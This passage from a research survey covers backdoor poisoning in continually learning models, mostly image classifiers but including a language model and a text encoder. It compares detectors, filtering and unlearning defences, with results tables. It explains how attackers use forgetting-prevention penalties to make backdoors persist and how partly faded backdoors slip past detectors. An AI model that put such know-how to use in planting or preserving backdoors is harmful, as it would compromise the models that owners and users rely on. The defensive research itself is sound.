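| Partial freezing | Cui and colleagues | Model before release | Before release | 100 | Yes, 67% |
| Replay, buffer contents unclear | Luo and Shu | Model before release | Before release | Above 98 | Compared with adapters only |
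| Frozen network with prompts | Nguyen and colleagues | Images of one class | First of 5 to 20 tasks | 71–100 | No |
| EWC, used by the attacker | Pham and colleagues | Model before release | Before release | 80 | Yes, 7% |
| Fixed EWC, used by the attacker | Lu and colleagues | Text encoder before release | Before release | 0 on specialised models | Yes, 100%, but with other changes |

Most of the high figures come from experiments without a control, so they show that a backdoor can coexist with a method that prevents forgetting, but not that the method protected the backdoor. Umer and Polikar's figure does not measure survival, because the model was not trained on a clean task after the poisoning.

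Only Cui and colleagues clearly compared an owner's update with and without protection against forgetting, and they tested one attack, designed to persist, on one language model. For elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best evidence is Pham and colleagues' experiment on an image classifier, in which the attacker used EWC's penalty to preserve a backdoor through clean training that otherwise erased it. Lu and colleagues got the opposite result because their penalty pulled the model towards clean weights, while Pham and colleagues' penalty pulled it towards backdoored ones.

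Literature searches found no experiment that varies the owner's $\lambda$, or the size of a clean buffer, while keeping the attack fixed and then training on clean tasks. Lu et al. varied the attacker's $\lambda$. Ariffin et al. tested buffers of 1%, 5% and 10%, but their attacker rewrites the stored samples after every stage. Guo et al. tested their attack on six methods but gave it more neurons against replay than against regularization.

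## Removing a backdoor from a model that keeps learning

Removing a backdoor means making the model forget one learned behaviour while keeping all the others. However, the owner of a continual learner has usually trained it to resist all forgetting. The owner may also no longer have the data needed to check that old skills survived the cleaning, or may not be allowed to keep it. One cleaning may not be enough either, since any later batch of data may contain new poison.

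Some repairs do more harm each time the owner repeats them. Fine-Pruning, for example, removes more neurons each time it is applied after an update, and Li and colleagues expect the network's accuracy to fall. Their own remedy raises and then lowers the learning rate within each update. It reduces accuracy very little, but they tested it on only three ordinary attacks.

### Detectors that expect a perfect backdoor

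Neural Cleanse and a similar detector, TABOR, look for a label that a model gives to nearly every image after an unusually small change to the image. They measure how unusual the change is with an anomaly index and treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

"Nearly every image" normally means 99% of images. A backdoor that works on 80% of triggered images is still dangerous, but its trigger no longer meets that threshold, so the search returns a larger change. Li and colleagues ran both detectors on CIFAR-10 models before and after a single clean update. The table gives the average index over five models of each kind.

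| Model | Neural Cleanse, before | Neural Cleanse, after | TABOR, before | TABOR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 1.52 | – | 1.84 | – |
| BadNets | 3.13 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Blend | 3.35 | 1.52 | 3.11 | 2.12 |
| WaNet | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.01 | 1.45 |

Both detectors found all three backdoors before the update. Afterwards, only TABOR found one, and only just.

Lowering the 99% requirement, the obvious fix, led to false alarms. At 50%, Neural Cleanse gave clean models an average index of 2.27, higher than the 2.11 it gave models with the Blend backdoor. At 25%, TABOR gave clean models 3.31, higher than it gave any of the backdoored ones. This is probably because even a clean model has weaknesses that let a small change redirect a quarter or half of all images, and these weaknesses differ from label to label.

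At a 75% threshold, neither detector flagged the clean models, but both missed WaNet. Li and colleagues report the lower thresholds only for models that had not yet been updated, so it is unclear whether 75% would be low enough to catch a partly faded backdoor.

### Filtering each task before the model learns it

Lin and colleagues try to keep poisoned data out of training. Their model has a large pretrained image network that never changes, and each new task adds a small "expert" made up of one extra layer and a classifier. The owner freezes each expert when its task ends. Freezing prevents forgetting, but it would also preserve any backdoor the expert had learned, so the data has to be filtered before the expert trains on it.

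In the purification step, the frozen network turns each image into a set of features, and the defence uses them to split every class into two clusters. Images with the same trigger tend to resemble one another, so the defence sets aside the tighter cluster and keeps the more scattered one. However, it normally keeps the whole class if the smaller cluster is more than 35% of it. Suppose a class labelled "cat" contains 5,000 cats and 500 patched dogs. If the clusters separate them, the dogs make up 9% of the class, and the defence sets them aside. A clean class might split into 3,000 and 2,000 images. The smaller cluster is then 40% of the class, so the defence would normally keep both.

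The recovery step tries to save useful images from the suspicious pile. After the new expert has trained on the purified data, the most confident expert proposes a new label for each suspicious image, so a patched dog might return as "dog". The defence accepts the label $y$ if the image's gradient for that label's classifier weights $w_y$ points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for a typical member of the class. That gradient is

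$$\nabla_{w_y} L = (p_y - 1)\,h$$

where $h$ is the image's feature vector and $p_y$ is the probability of the label. Since $p_y - 1$ is negative for every image, two gradients point in the same direction exactly when the two feature vectors do. The test is therefore an ordinary comparison of features. The paper reports that gradients separate good corrections from bad ones better than feature distances do, but it also acknowledges that such a comparison can involve two different sets of features.

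At test time, the model sends each image to the expert whose stored class averages are closest to the image's features.

### Three attacks at 5% poison

Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of every task with BadNets, the Latent Task Backdoor or CBACL. The last of these comes from *Red alarm: Controllable backdoor attack in continual learning*, which Gao and Liu published in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2025. As Lin and colleagues describe it, CBACL ties triggered images to fixed "anchor" features so that the backdoor can cope with labels that change between tasks. Their version blends a pattern into the image and trains with a triplet loss, which in its usual form is

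$$\max(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m)$$

Here $a$ would be the anchor, $p$ the features of a triggered image and $n$ those of an image from another class. The loss reaches zero once the triggered image is at least the margin $m$ closer to the anchor than the other image is. In these experiments the main network was frozen, so the loss could move features only in the small trainable layers, which may have weakened the attack.

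The table compares the defence with GEM, an undefended replay method related to A-GEM. GEM was the most accurate of the 11 comparison methods on clean data. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Attack | GEM, clean accuracy | GEM, ASR | Defence, clean accuracy | Defence, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 93.7 | 47.2 | 99.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent Task Backdoor | 94.1 | 18.2 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
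| CIFAR-10 | CBACL | 95.7 | 10.8 | 99.2 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 75.3 | 2.5 | 90.9 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent Task Backdoor | 73.5 | 14.5 | 92.2 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBACL | 75.3 | 1.9 | 91.5 | 0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 81.3 | 2.9 | 91.2 | 0.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Latent Task Backdoor | 67.6 | 20.3 | 92.1 | 1.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CBACL | 81.3 | 3.6 | 91.8 | 0.5 |

The defence nearly eliminated all three backdoors, but several of them hardly worked on GEM either. The results come from single runs, and some comparison figures are erratic. For instance, plain fine-tuning had a clean accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-100 without an attack and 74% with BadNets.

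A comparison on CIFAR-100 with BadNets, averaged over three runs, tests the defence better. Filtering raised the expanding network's clean accuracy from 89.9% to 91.2% and cut its ASR from 27.5% to 0.08%. Leaving out the label correction changed little (91.4% accuracy and 0.14% ASR), so purification seems to account for most of the improvement.

The purification may have been tested on poisoned images that were easy to detect. It automatically sets aside any image whose label does not belong to the current task. In the one experiment for which the paper states the target class, that class belonged to the first of five tasks, so the labels alone were enough to identify the poisoned images in the other four. If the main experiments also used a fixed target, they are weak evidence about how well the purification handles poison with more plausible labels.

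The defence stores no old images, but it adds about half a million weights per task and trains for six passes through the data, compared with one for the other methods. It cannot clean a model that already has a backdoor. Lin and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to it, or against PBTO, the attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, which targets this setting.

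### Unlearning as a third task

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from a model that already has a backdoor and treat its history as three successive tasks: a clean task, a backdoor task and an unlearning task. Real networks learn clean and poisoned images together, but the researchers justify separating them by citing earlier findings that clean and backdoor training often change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so neither disturbs the other much.

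Let $f_c$, $f_b$ and $f_u$ be the model after each task, with weights $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$. Unlearning is complete if $f_u(x) = f_c(x)$ for clean and triggered images alike. In the ideal case, the backdoor task changes the outputs only for triggered images. If it raises a patched dog's "cat" score from 1 to 9, the unlearning task has to lower that score by 8 and leave the scores of ordinary photographs alone. In a linear approximation of the network, this happens if the weights retrace their path:

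$$\theta_u - \theta_b = -(\theta_b - \theta_c)$$

Moving the weights in this direction is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one as the paper states, because other changes to the weights could produce the same outputs.

The defender knows neither the clean model $\theta_c$ nor the trigger. The proposed remedy, BI-BAU, approximates both using a small set of clean images. It alternates between two steps. The first alters each image until the backdoored model misclassifies it but the partly repaired model, which stands in for $\theta_c$, still classifies it correctly. The second trains the partly repaired model to give these altered images their correct labels.

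Two penalties guide the training. One is ordinary EWC, which protects the weights that matter for clean images. The other reverses EWC:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\theta-\theta_b)^T F_u\,(\theta-\theta_b)}$$

$F_u$ is the Fisher importance calculated on the altered images. The penalty is 1 when the weights are at their backdoored values. It falls to 0.25 when the weighted squared distance from those values reaches 3, and to 0.1 when it reaches 9. Training therefore moves the weights that the backdoor appears to use.

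On CIFAR-10, with clean images equal to 5% of the training set, BI-BAU reduced the average attack success rate of eight attacks from 99.6% to 1.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.6%. Neural Cleanse, used as a repair method, kept accuracy at 89.2% but left an attack success rate of 28.1%.

### How easily a removed backdoor returns

A low ASR after cleaning does not show that the backdoor is gone. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the cleaned models on a small set of images, at most five of them poisoned. The same fine-tuning largely failed to implant a backdoor in models that had never had one. The table shows averages over ten attacks, in per cent. SAU, ANP and PAM are earlier repair methods, and the last row is an ideal case where the defender knows the real trigger.

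| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 |
| BI-BAU | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Training with the real trigger | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

If a model keeps learning, a few poisoned samples in a later batch might be enough to restore a backdoor that the model's owner believes is gone.

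Another of their experiments offers evidence on whether protection against forgetting also protects backdoors. Across four attacks, the two-step training without extra terms gave a clean accuracy of 85.1% and an ASR of 66% after the poisoned fine-tuning. Adding only the terms that preserve clean knowledge, one of which is EWC, raised accuracy to 87.1% and the ASR to 75%, with the ASR rising for every attack. Adding the terms aimed at the backdoor as well reduced the ASR to 5.5%, with an accuracy of 84.2%. The experiment did not test EWC separately, so its share of the effect is unknown.

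The published results probably overstate how well BI-BAU would work in practice. Zhu and colleagues used different settings for attacks whose features overlap with those of clean images, but a real defender would not know which kind of attack to expect. When they designed attacks to increase this overlap, BI-BAU still cut the ASR to about 6%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points, to 74.8%. They also never taught the cleaned models a new task. For a continual learner, the clean images would presumably have to cover every earlier task, which would be hard for an owner who cannot store old data.

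### Defences against attacks built for continual learners

Few defences have faced an attack designed to survive continual learning. The table lists the main tests, with ASR in per cent.

| Defence | Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and experts (Lin and colleagues) | Latent Task Backdoor and CBACL | 2–20 on GEM | 0.1–1.2 | Extra weights for every task and longer training |
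| SentiNet | Latent Task Backdoor, adapted to the defence | 90 | 89.5 | About 2 points of accuracy |
| I-BAU | Latent Task Backdoor, adapted to the defence | 90 | 88 | About 4 points of accuracy |
| Resetting the output layer | Prompt-based attack (Nguyen and colleagues) | Above 99 | 0 | About 5 points of accuracy and stored images from every task |

Fine-Pruning failed against the neuron-level backdoor of Jiang and colleagues and only weakened the fairness backdoor of Luo and Shu. Ordinary fine-tuning had little effect on the attack by Pham and colleagues, who designed it to resist fine-tuning.

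Zhu and colleagues did not test BI-BAU on any of these attacks. The Latent Task Backdoor would be a hard test because it uses neurons that also matter for clean images. BI-BAU's ordinary EWC penalty would hold the weights of those neurons at their backdoored values, while its reversed EWC penalty would push them away.
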